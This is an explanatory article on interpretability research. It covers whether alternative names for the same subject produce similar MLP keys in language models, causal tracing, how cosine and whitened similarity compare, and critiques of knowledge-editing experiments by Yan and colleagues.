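# Do different phrasings of the same subject get similar internal representations in language models?

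## How a language model represents the subject of a sentence

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", a competent model continues with "Europe". To do this, it has to turn the country's name into vectors (lists of numbers), because the parts of the network that supply the fact operate only on vectors. "The Republic of Slovenia" refers to the same country but produces its own vectors, which may not be close to the ones for "Slovenia". How close they are bears on whether a model that gives the right continent for one name will also give it for the other.

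Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Slovenia, belongs to the continent of, Europe). The subject is the entity itself, in this case the country. A string that names the entity is a surface form, and any surface form other than the usual one is an alias.

### Tokens, hidden states and keys

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, from whom the Slovenia example comes, show the name in two pieces, "Sloven" and "ia". Each token gets a starting vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. (GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind much of the early work, has 48 layers.) The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating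 and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ is what the attention module adds and $m$ is what the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds.

Information moves between positions only through attention. In GPT, LLaMA and most other language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. So the vector at "Sloven" contains no information about the "ia" that follows, and the vector at "ia" can combine both pieces but contains no information about "belongs to the continent of". In this prompt, the subject's hidden states are therefore the same whatever question follows the name. If the name came later in the sentence, its vectors could also include information about the question. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues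 (2025) get around this restriction by feeding in each sentence twice and taking the name's vector from the second copy, where it can attend to the whole first copy.

The MLP works on one position at a time, with two matrices. The up-projection $W_{fc}$ expands the incoming vector into a longer one, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on the result, and the down-projection $W_{proj}$ brings it back to the original length. The vector between the two steps is the key:

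$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,x), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector (the hidden state from the layer below plus what attention has just added, after a normalising step) and $m$ is the MLP's contribution to the update above. The name "key" comes from a way of thinking about the second matrix. Meng and colleagues treat it as a linear associative memory, a table of stored pairs in which multiplying the matrix by a key returns the value stored with it. On that view the key at "ia" acts as the lookup term for Slovenia, and what the matrix returns is a vector that carries properties of the country. (Attention has keys of its own, which are unrelated.)

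The key for a name varies somewhat even when the wording of the name stays the same, because attention mixes in whatever precedes it. Meng and colleagues allow for this by generating 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, putting each in front of the subject, and averaging the keys. In later studies, the "original key" of a subject is often an average of this kind.

### Why researchers read the subject at its last token

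A name of five tokens has five hidden states at every layer, so a study that compares names has to pick one of them or pool them. Studies commonly use the state at the last subject token, the final word piece of the name ("ia" in the example). One reason is that attention only runs backward, so the state at any earlier token is computed without the full name. Experiments also support this choice.

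Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and ran each one three ways. In the clean run, they processed the prompt normally and saved every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they added enough random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens to cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. In the third run, they used the same noisy input but put one saved hidden state back in its place and let the computation continue. If restoring a single hidden state brings the answer back, that state must hold much of the information the noise destroyed.

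Restoring hidden states had a strong effect at two sites. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring the hidden state at layer 15 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of the drop caused by the noise. Restoring MLP outputs at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs the same way recovered only 1.6. Freezing the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state stopped restoration of the lowest layers from helping, which suggests that early hidden states matter mostly as input to the MLPs above them.

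Causal tracing shows which vectors suffice to restore an answer, but not the path that information takes in an undisturbed run. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied that path in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention. For GPT-2 and GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model), they took about 1,200 prompts each that the model answered correctly, and stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45% at earlier layers. Some of the 60% is an artefact, because GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token in the prompt, which is often part of the subject. When the first position was left unblocked,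 the drop was up to 40%.

They then tested the last-token assumption directly in GPT-2 by letting the prompt's final token attend to only one position in the subject. The prediction usually survived when that position was the last subject token; otherwise, its probability typically fell by 50–100%. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for using the last subject token to represent the subject.

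To study what the vector at the subject's last token contains, Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above other positions. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs lowered it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. They propose that the model recalls a fact in three steps: early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to its last token, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention there extracts the attribute that fits the relation. They acknowledge that projecting onto the vocabulary only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers.

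These results are all averages, and Meng and colleagues show traces of individual names in which the last token isn't decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the lookup that leads to Microsoft happens at "Windows". The model's prediction that "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters in Tokyo doesn't depend on "Electric", and its prediction of where "Madame de Montesson" died seems to depend mainly on the title "Madame". For names like these, comparing last-token vectors could miss the position where the model mainly identifies the subject.

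### What later work confirms and qualifies

The importance of the last subject token has held up better than the role of early MLPs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found that the last subject token mattered throughout. In GPT and LLaMA models the early MLPs carried the effect, as in earlier work, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLPs. The evidence for this difference is mixed. Corrupting those attention layers during tracing barely reduced the effect, and only zeroing the modules' outputs supported a larger role for attention. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the causal-tracing group, had already reported a strong early-attention effect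 at the last subject token of GPT-J and attributed it to the model recognising the pieces as one name.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, find that the last subject token is also important in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. These models fill in blanks over several rounds, and their attention runs in both directions, so every token in a name can attend to every other. Both models show the same early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token, though it is weaker and more spread out, which suggests that backward-only attention isn't the whole reason for that token's importance. LLaDA's result is stronger evidence because it was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited the pattern. Editing a fact at the first subject token also works fairly well in these models. For ordinary Qwen2.5-7B,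 Park and Jo find that the MLPs are the main site and attention is secondary. This seems to conflict with the ranking of Choe and colleagues, though their main Qwen results come from a smaller model.

There is less support for the idea that a single layer holds the fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for a minimal set of layers that still produced "German" when the other layers received vectors from a run on another name, such as Bill Gates. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set that also worked. Hase and others had already found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact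 are often not the best ones for changing it. A key comes from only one layer, so two names whose keys differ there might still lead to the same answer through other layers.

### Three ways to change the subject

Yan and colleagues make three changes to a prompt and measure how far the subject's key moves. They read keys at layer 5 of LLaMA-2, mostly for subjects from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of facts.

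A subject rephrase replaces the subject with another name for the same thing. Sakata and colleagues asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for ten rephrases of each subject. "Republic of Slovenia" still ends in the tokens "Sloven" and "ia", so any change in the key, which is taken at the name's last token, must come from the words before them. Other aliases share much less. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are two names for one team, but they end in different words, so their keys are taken at unrelated tokens. Rewording the question, as in "Slovenia is located on the continent of", can't affect the key because the new words come after the name.

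Adding irrelevant text changes the context around the subject's name but not the name itself. Yan and colleagues use random 512-token passages from Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The passage has to come before the subject because, in a model where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, later text can't affect the subject's key. Of the three changes, this is the cleanest test of stability because the name still refers to the same country, and an unrelated passage gives no reason to interpret it differently.

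Shuffling puts the name's word pieces in random order, so that "Sloven", "ia" becomes "ia", "Sloven". The result is not a true equivalent, because nobody uses it for the country and order often decides what a name refers to ("Virginia West" would be a person, not the state of West Virginia). Shuffling therefore tests sensitivity to order rather than meaning, and a large shift in the key doesn't show that the model fails to recognise a synonym. Shuffling also often changes which piece comes last, so the keys before and after come from different tokens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffled string doesn't keep the meaning, but they still count shuffling as a test of robustness alongside the other two.

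### The intuition under test

These changes test the intuition that, in the words of Yan and colleagues, "semantically equivalent subjects should have similar representations". The associative-memory view gives this intuition some support. Let $k$ be the key for "Slovenia" and $k'$ the key for "the Republic of Slovenia". The down-projection is linear, so its two outputs differ by $W_{proj}(k' - k)$. If the keys nearly coincide, so do the outputs, and the layer supplies the same properties for both names. The model would then need to store Slovenia's continent, capital and currency only once. (The keys of different subjects must also stay apart, or the layer would supply Slovakia's capital for Slovenia.) If the keys for the two names are far apart, the layer is not guaranteed to supply the same properties for both. Training would then have to attach the facts to each name separately, or another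 part of the network would have to compensate.

However, very different keys can still return the same value. The down-projection maps longer vectors to shorter ones, so some differences between keys are lost, and any part of $k' - k$ that the matrix sends to zero has no effect on recall. Dissimilar keys are therefore a reason to suspect that recall will vary with the name, but only testing the model's answers can settle whether it does. A knowledge edit, a targeted weight change that aims to replace one fact, depends more closely on the key, because methods of the kind Meng and colleagues developed associate the new value with a key computed from a single surface form.

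## How similarity between two representations is measured

Cosine similarity and whitened similarity can give opposite results for the same pair of vectors, such as those for "Slovenia" and "the Republic of Slovenia". Most research on representations uses cosine similarity, while research on knowledge editing uses whitened similarity.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

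$$\text{cosine}(a, b) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_n b_n}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Hidden states in language models don't spread out evenly in all directions. If they did, unrelated pairs would score about 0 on average, and a score of 0.6 would be strong evidence of a relation.

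Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how unevenly word representations are spread across directions in ELMo, BERT and a 12-layer GPT-2. The study sampled random words from different sentences and averaged the cosine similarity between their representations at each layer. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until almost any two words in the last layer had a cosine near 1. This crowding into a narrow cone is called anisotropy.

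Because of anisotropy, even vectors with a high cosine can be less similar than those of unrelated words. For example, this happens if the vectors for one word in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95 but those for random words average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore computes the average cosine between random words at each layer and subtracts it from the score.

A few dimensions can produce this effect because the formula adds a separate term for each dimension, so one with a large value of the same sign in every vector raises every pair's score. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these terms for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They found that one to five of the 768 dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, often dominated the result. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension contributed more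 than 99% of the average cosine. The most dominant dimension in XLNet's final layer had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

In late layers, a few rogue dimensions determine which pairs look alike. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimensions and measured how much of the variance in the original scores the rest could explain. In GPT-2's final layer, the remaining dimensions explained 82% after one was removed and 23% after three were. In layer 11 of BERT, they explained under 5% after the first removal. Subtracting a baseline can't fix this, because it only corrects for dimensions with constant values, which raise all scores together and leave the rest of the vector to determine which pairs score highest.

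It isn't clear how much models depend on these outlier dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions barely changed. The mismatch between the dimensions' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites other work from 2021 in which removing outlier dimensions made BERT perform worse.

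Of the corrections Timkey and van Schijndel tried, standardisation worked best. It subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary widely from token to token.

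### The same problem in newer models

Newer models have the same problem, and in some it is extreme. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models from five families. The average cosine between random hidden states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers compared, and was highest in Qwen3-8B. In the Qwen3 models, two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer compared.

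Holmström and colleagues then trained probes (simple classifiers) to identify which of ten languages a token came from. At the affected layers, probes given only the high-variance directions did no better than chance, while probes given only the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time. A similarity measure dominated by the high-variance directions would have missed this information. They note that anisotropy doesn't seem to harm the models, since the most anisotropic families also transferred best between languages. They recommend that researchers report the average cosine between random representations next to any similarity score.

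Some of the distortion comes from massive activations, which appear in very few dimensions, and these stay the same from input to input. By the usual definition, a model has them if its largest hidden-state value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median (restated in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025). *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their onset to one MLP layer and a single channel of its input. When that channel passes a threshold, a few columns of the layer's down-projection matrix dominate the layer's output, and those columns already have the same pattern of values as the massive activations.

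Cosine similarity is more reliable in sentence-embedding models than in ordinary language models, because developers fine-tune only the embedding models to make it track meaning. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) treats raw cosine as unreliable for code models and sets a baseline at each layer from 10,000 random pairs.

These studies measured hidden states or averages of them, not MLP keys. A key is computed by passing a hidden state through another matrix and a nonlinear function, so the distortion may be larger or smaller in keys.

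### Whitened similarity

The whitened similarity of two keys is

$$k_1^{T} C^{-1} k_2$$

where $C$ describes what keys look like in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. One way to picture the calculation is to take the key $k$ at each token, form the matrix $kk^T$ and average these matrices over all tokens. The diagonal of $C$ then contains the mean square of each dimension, and the other entries show which dimensions tend to be large together. Each layer of each model needs its own $C$.

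Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, point out that this is an ordinary dot product between rescaled keys:

$$k_1^{T} C^{-1} k_2 = (C^{-1/2}k_1) \cdot (C^{-1/2}k_2)$$

This rescaling, called whitening, shrinks the directions in which keys are usually large and stretches those in which they are usually small, so that keys from ordinary text have the same mean square in every direction. Two keys then score high only if they share something unusual among keys.

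Unlike standardisation, whitening doesn't subtract the mean, but a component that all keys share still adds to $C$, so whitening shrinks it along with other large components. Whitening can also correct a dominant direction that spans many dimensions, which standardisation can miss because it treats each dimension separately.

A two-dimensional example shows how far the two measures can disagree. Suppose that in ordinary text the first dimension has a mean square of 100, the second has a mean square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then

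$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_1 = (10, 1), \qquad k_2 = (10, -1)$$

The dot product of the keys is 100 − 1 = 99 and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Their whitened similarity is 10 × 10 / 100 + 1 × (−1) / 1 = 0, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for $k_1$ with itself. The keys are therefore nearly identical by cosine but unrelated by whitened similarity. Cosine gives most of the weight to the value of 10, which is typical of keys in this text. Whitening turns the keys into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so the difference in the second dimension counts as much as the agreement in the first.

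### Raw and normalised scores

A whitened score of 0 has a clear meaning, but a score of 2, or of 2,000, means little until it is compared with a key's similarity to itself. The normalised form makes that comparison:

$$p(k_1, k_2) = \frac{k_1^{T} C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^{T} C^{-1} k_1}$$

An identical key scores 1, and a key at right angles after whitening scores 0. Most scores of interest lie between 0 and 1, but scores can be negative, and they can exceed 1 when the second key is longer. In the example, (20, 2) scores 2 against (10, 1), while (10, 1) scores 0.5 against (20, 2). Hu and colleagues divide by the self-similarity of only one key because this ratio determines how far an edit made at $k_1$ carries over to $k_2$.

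Yan and colleagues normalise the scores for rephrased subjects but give raw scores when they look for unrelated text whose keys resemble a subject's. For example, "Michael Jordan" has a raw score of 3,898.8 against a passage that ends in "Kobe". This can't be compared with a normalised score such as 0.3, because converting it would require the self-similarity of the "Michael Jordan" key, which they don't report.

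If $C$ is an average over tokens, raw scores run into the thousands because keys have thousands of entries. Averaged over those tokens, a key's self-similarity is exactly the number of entries in the key, which is 2 in the example above and 11,008 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. A raw score of 3,898.8 would then be about a third of the average self-similarity, though a particular subject's self-similarity could be far from average. If $C$ were a sum over tokens, every raw score would be divided by the number of tokens, and the normalised scores wouldn't change.

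### Random-key baselines

Normalised scores still need a baseline. Hu and colleagues computed them between keys for different facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. The scores peaked sharply at zero in every layer, but with heavy tails, so some pairs of unrelated facts scored well away from zero. A score of 0.05 or 0.1 between two names for Slovenia therefore has to be compared with the scores between unrelated facts.

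A random-key baseline shows how much variation to expect by chance. The researcher draws keys from randomly chosen text, scores them in pairs with the same $C$ at the same layer, and compares the whole distribution of scores with the distribution for rephrased subjects. A score in the range where the two distributions overlap is weak evidence that two names refer to the same subject.

Beating this baseline is a fairly weak test, because different subjects can also have very similar keys. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with "Slovenia" and "Croatia", both names of European countries. If "the Republic of Slovenia" scores well above random text but no higher than "Croatia", the keys may reflect the kind of thing named rather than the specific country. Testing whether keys identify a specific subject requires a second baseline of closely related subjects.

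Shared spelling can also raise a similarity score. Names that end in the same token start from the same vector at the position where researchers read the key. For example, "Bank of Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" end the same way but name different things. A random-key baseline doesn't control for this, because random keys rarely share a final token. Comparing different subjects whose names end in the same token would control for it.

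### How the layer and the token affect a score

The baseline has to come from the same layer as the score. Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between random words rises across GPT-2's layers, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in Llama models it jumps at the second layer and then falls. A cosine that is unremarkable at one layer could therefore be high at the next. Whitening accounts for these differences better because each layer has its own $C$, but a whitened score still describes only that layer.

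The choice of token to compare matters because the first position in a prompt often behaves differently from the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was above 0.99 between tokens in first position and 0.623 between tokens elsewhere. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3-4B, where the token with massive activations keeps almost the same hidden state whatever the input.

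A token like this can dominate an average over a whole name or sentence. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes early tests in which averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones. A single early token caused this, and the researchers had to exclude the first position for Qwen2 and Phi-3.

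Studies that read the last subject token usually avoid the problem, but it could affect a one-token name such as "France" at the start of a prompt if the model adds no start marker. Meng and colleagues put other text before the name when they average keys, so the name is no longer in the first position.

### What the scores can answer

Cosine similarity, compared with a baseline from the same layer, can show whether the representations of two names point in more similar directions than those of random words. It can't show what the names have in common, and in some layers the result may depend almost entirely on a few rogue dimensions. Whitened similarity is better for testing whether two keys share anything distinctive, and it can be used directly to predict how far an edit reaches. But it gives more weight to directions in which keys are usually small, regardless of how much those directions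 affect the model's output. It is also sensitive to errors in $C$, because inverting the matrix magnifies errors in the directions where keys are smallest, so estimating $C$ takes far more tokens than a key has entries.

Neither formula includes the down-projection matrix, so neither can establish whether the layer supplies the same properties for both names.

Both measures also reduce thousands of directions to one number, which can hide a small shared signal. Suppose the whitened keys for two names match in 100 of LLaMA-2's 11,008 directions and are unrelated in the rest. If all directions carry similar weight, the normalised score is about 0.01, which would be hard to tell from chance. A probe that had learned to use those 100 directions might still identify the country every time. Similarly, Holmström and colleagues' probes recovered the language from directions that held only 2% of the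 variance.

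## Direct measurements of rephrased, shuffled and displaced subjects

Yan and colleagues found that changing a subject's name usually changes its key substantially. In LLaMA-2, replacing the name with an alias or shuffling its word pieces generally cut the normalised whitened similarity from 1 to below 0.4, and some scores were no higher than those between random keys. Putting irrelevant text before an unchanged name had a smaller and more variable effect, with scores between about 0.2 and 0.9.

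These figures come from the revised version of the paper, which Yan and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025. The stronger claim that the similarity between two names for one subject is often near zero comes from the 2024 version, which has a different comparison with lower scores.

### The experiment

Yan and colleagues used 100 facts from CounterFact that the model could complete correctly when given the subject's usual name. To get aliases, they prompted gpt-4o-mini with "Give 10 rephrases representing the same entity", followed by the name. They also shuffled each name's tokens into ten random orders. They read the keys at layer 5, as earlier editing experiments had done.

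Whitened similarity matters here because of what it implies about a lookup. Suppose the down-projection matrix stores the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ with the values $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and a new key $\hat{k}$ comes in. Yan and colleagues show that the layer then returns a weighted sum of the stored values:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = k_i^{T} C^{-1} \hat{k}$$

The weight on each stored value is the whitened similarity between its key and the new key. In this derivation, $C$ is the sum of $k_i k_i^T$ over the stored keys. If the key for "the Republic of Slovenia" has low similarity to the key for "Slovenia", the layer retrieves little of what it stored under the short name when given the long one.

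Recall can still succeed in that case, because the sum also includes any keys that training attached to the long name.

### What a score below 0.4 means

The normalised score measures how much of the original key remains in the new one. Unlike cosine similarity, it doesn't fall when a key gains an unrelated component. If "Republic" added a component about forms of government, at right angles to the "Slovenia" key after whitening, the score would stay at 1. A score of 0.3 means that the component along the original key has shrunk to 30% of its former size.

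A score of 0.3 is nevertheless far above chance. The size of a typical random score follows from the definition of $C$. Let $k_1$ be a subject's key and $k$ the key of a random token in ordinary text, with $C$ now the average of $kk^T$ over such tokens. Then

$$E\left[(k_1^{T} C^{-1} k)^2\right] = k_1^{T} C^{-1}\, E[kk^{T}]\, C^{-1} k_1 = k_1^{T} C^{-1} k_1$$

The mean square of the random scores therefore equals the key's similarity with itself. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, that self-similarity averages 11,008, so a typical random score is about $\sqrt{11{,}008}$, or 105, which is about 0.01 after normalising.

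This is only a rough guide, because a given subject's self-similarity may be far from average and the distribution has heavy tails. But it suggests that most of the range between 0 and 0.4 is well above the random level. An alias that scores 0.3 has lost most of the original key but still shares much more with it than random text does, while a score of 0.01 means that no similarity is detectable with this measure.

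### Why the 2024 version shows lower similarity

In the 2024 version, Yan and colleagues compared the rephrases of a subject with each other rather than with the original name. Each subject's ten rephrases form 45 pairs, so 100 subjects give about 4,500 similarity scores. Some pairs were very similar, but a substantial share of the scores were near zero, like those of the random keys, and some were negative.

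| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Keys compared | Pairs of rephrases | Each altered name with the original |
| Score | Raw | Normalised, so the original scores 1 |
| Irrelevant context | 300 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Result for rephrases | Much of the distribution near zero, some scores negative | Generally below 0.4, some at the random level |

The two results are compatible because two aliases can each be moderately close to the usual name while being almost unrelated to each other. Suppose that each alias has a whitened similarity of 0.3 with the usual name, that all three keys have the same length after whitening, and that the aliases share nothing else. Their similarity with each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

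Plotting raw scores may also have made the 2024 result look starker. A score of 500 is about five times a typical random score, but it appears close to zero on an axis that runs into the thousands.

Yan and colleagues were puzzled by the negative scores and called for further investigation. These scores may not need a special explanation, since scores that scatter around zero will often fall below it. A strongly negative score would be more surprising, because it would mean that the layer subtracts part of what it stored under the other name.

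The claim that similarity is "often near zero" comes from the 2024 comparison and applies to pairs of aliases. For an alias and the usual name, the 2025 version supports the weaker claim that similarity is generally below 0.4 and sometimes no better than chance. This claim is more useful in practice, because the typical worry is that a model has a fact under the usual name and someone asks about it under another. The appendix of the 2025 version still describes the comparison as one between pairs of aliases, which conflicts with the main text.

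### The Slovenia plot

Yan and colleagues also plotted the keys for a single subject, Slovenia, using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the keys varied most. When the name followed a long irrelevant passage, its keys were close to the original. Keys for some rephrasings were also close, but those for other rephrasings and for shuffled names were far away.

The three changes rank in the same order on the plot and in the scores, but displacement looks milder on the plot. "Slovenia" shifts only slightly there after irrelevant text, whereas the whitened scores for displaced subjects fall to about 0.2. Slovenia may be one of the stable cases. The method could also explain some of the gap, because PCA on unwhitened keys is dominated by the directions in which keys vary most, and whitening shrinks those directions. A key can therefore move very little on the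 plot and still change a lot in directions that the plot leaves out.

It is also weak evidence about shuffling. "Slovenia" has only two tokens, so the ten random shuffles can produce only one new string, "ia Sloven".

### Problems with the design

The biggest problem is that aliases and shuffled names often end in a different token from the original name, while adding irrelevant text doesn't change the name's final token. At layer 5, a key probably still depends heavily on the token at its own position, because only a few layers of attention have mixed in information from other tokens. If the key depended only on that token, displacement would have the least effect, and rephrasing and shuffling would have much larger effects. Yan and colleagues found this pattern, so it can't show on its own how well the model identifies the subject.

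The published distributions pool aliases that keep the usual name's final token with aliases that don't. Separating the two groups would help. If aliases with the same final token scored near 1 and the rest near 0, the experiment would mostly have measured spelling. The comparison would still need different subjects with the same final token as a control.

A second problem is that nobody seems to have checked whether the rephrases meant the same as the original subjects. Countries have official names and abbreviations, but it's hard to think of ten other names for other CounterFact subjects, such as the BMW Z3 or Pasquale Di Sabatino. A model asked for ten will probably fill the list with descriptions and loose substitutes. "New Zealand Maori Rugby", for example, could mean the sport or its organisers as easily as the team. The key for such a phrase ought to differ from the original subject's,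 so a low score isn't a failure.

The filter on facts ensures that LLaMA-2 has learned the fact under the subject's usual name, but not that it has learned to connect the alias with the subject. When it hasn't, a dissimilar key reflects missing knowledge and is weak evidence of how the model represents names it has learned. Unfamiliar aliases and loose rephrases both lower the scores, so the results probably understate the similarity between well-known, exact aliases.

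The measurements cover one layer of one model, layer 5 of LLaMA-2, which is early in the network. Geva and colleagues found in older models that the representation at the last subject token keeps accumulating attributes in later layers, so the representations of two names could still converge after layer 5 even if their keys are far apart there. Yan and colleagues included Qwen and Mistral models in the 2025 version, but only to test their method of making edits more robust.

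### Different subjects with close keys

Low similarity between aliases would matter less if the keys of different subjects were always even less similar. To check this, Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikitext-103 for keys with a high whitened similarity to CounterFact subjects. They excluded text that mentioned the subject and kept the ten closest matches for each one. Many matches had raw scores above 2,500.

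They list the top match for five subjects. The last column below shows each score divided by 11,008, the model's average self-similarity, as a rough estimate of the normalised score.

| Subject | Closest unrelated passage ends in | Raw score | Rough normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmitt Smith | Tom Glavine | 8,469.9 | 0.77 |
| East China Normal University | Gongxian County | 6,798.2 | 0.62 |
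| Michael Jordan | Kobe | 3,898.8 | 0.35 |
| BMW Z3 | Toyota Celica | 3,570.2 | 0.32 |
| Pasquale Di Sabatino | Giovanni Costanzio Caracciolo | 2,190.6 | 0.20 |

The subjects in each pair are similar kinds of thing. Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant were both basketball stars, the Z3 and the Celica are both sporty cars, and the last pair are both Italian names. Yan and colleagues relate this to distributional semantics, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Some of the matches are fairly loose, though. Emmitt Smith played American football and Tom Glavine was a baseball pitcher, yet their pair has the highest score of the five.

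If the rough normalised scores are about right, some of these unrelated passages are at least as close to the subject's key as its own aliases usually are. That would be a problem for the associative-memory view, since a lookup for Glavine would return more of what the layer stored under "Emmitt Smith" than a lookup for an alias of Smith would. But the last column could be far off for any single subject, so the comparison would need each subject's actual self-similarity.

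Each match is also an extreme case, chosen as the best among tens of millions of tokens, so it doesn't show how close two subjects typically are. But the size of the search doesn't fully explain the scores. If random scores followed a bell curve with a typical size of 105, the highest of 80 million would be around 600, and the score for "Kobe" is more than six times that. The true distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve, but the matches pair subjects of the same kind, which suggests that the tails contain real similarities in meaning and not just noise.

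Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's own keys can't be both robust to changes of name and specific to one subject. They show that both kinds of failure occur in the same layer, but not how often a different subject's key is closer to the original subject's key than an alias's key is.

### The same name in different prompts

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) compared the keys that an editing method computes in GPT-J for two facts about the same subject, with the subject's name unchanged. The cosine similarity was close to 1, which gives an idea of how high similarity can go.

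That result is almost guaranteed. Their example subject is the film *Double Xposure*, and the prompts about it give the title first, then the relation, as in "came into existence on". The words that differ come after the title, so the keys match apart from the effect of the random text that the method puts in front. The measurement doesn't test whether another name for the same subject would produce a similar key.

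Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, ran a harder test on newer models. They wrote each fact as a statement, a question, and a question with instructions on how to answer. The subject's name stays the same, but the text before it changes. In "The CEO of Apple is", only a few words come before "Apple", while in the version with instructions, a whole sentence and part of a question do. The test is close to displacement, but the added text is relevant rather than a random passage.

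They used 200 samples from a collection of facts that Duan and colleagues had built, with several facts per subject:

| Model | Same subject, different prompt forms | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | above 0.84 | 0.11 |

These are average cosine similarities between keys. The Qwen figures seem to come from layer 8, which Liu and colleagues used for their main analysis. The similarity between different subjects stayed near zero in layers 7 to 11 of the same model, and in layers 15 and 17 of the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

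The low cosines for different subjects also suggest that the keys in these layers largely lack the anisotropy found in hidden states. Because unrelated subjects have cosines of only 0.04 or 0.11, a cosine of 0.9 for the same name is strong evidence of stability.

Some different subjects have much closer keys. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine rose to around 0.5 for closely related pairs such as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". Liu and colleagues also looked at the two presidents Bush. Both pairs share most of their spelling as well as their meaning, so they can't show which of these brings the keys together. The pair Michael Jordan and Kobe suggests that similar meaning can be enough, since their names have no part in common.

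### Why cosine and whitened scores disagree

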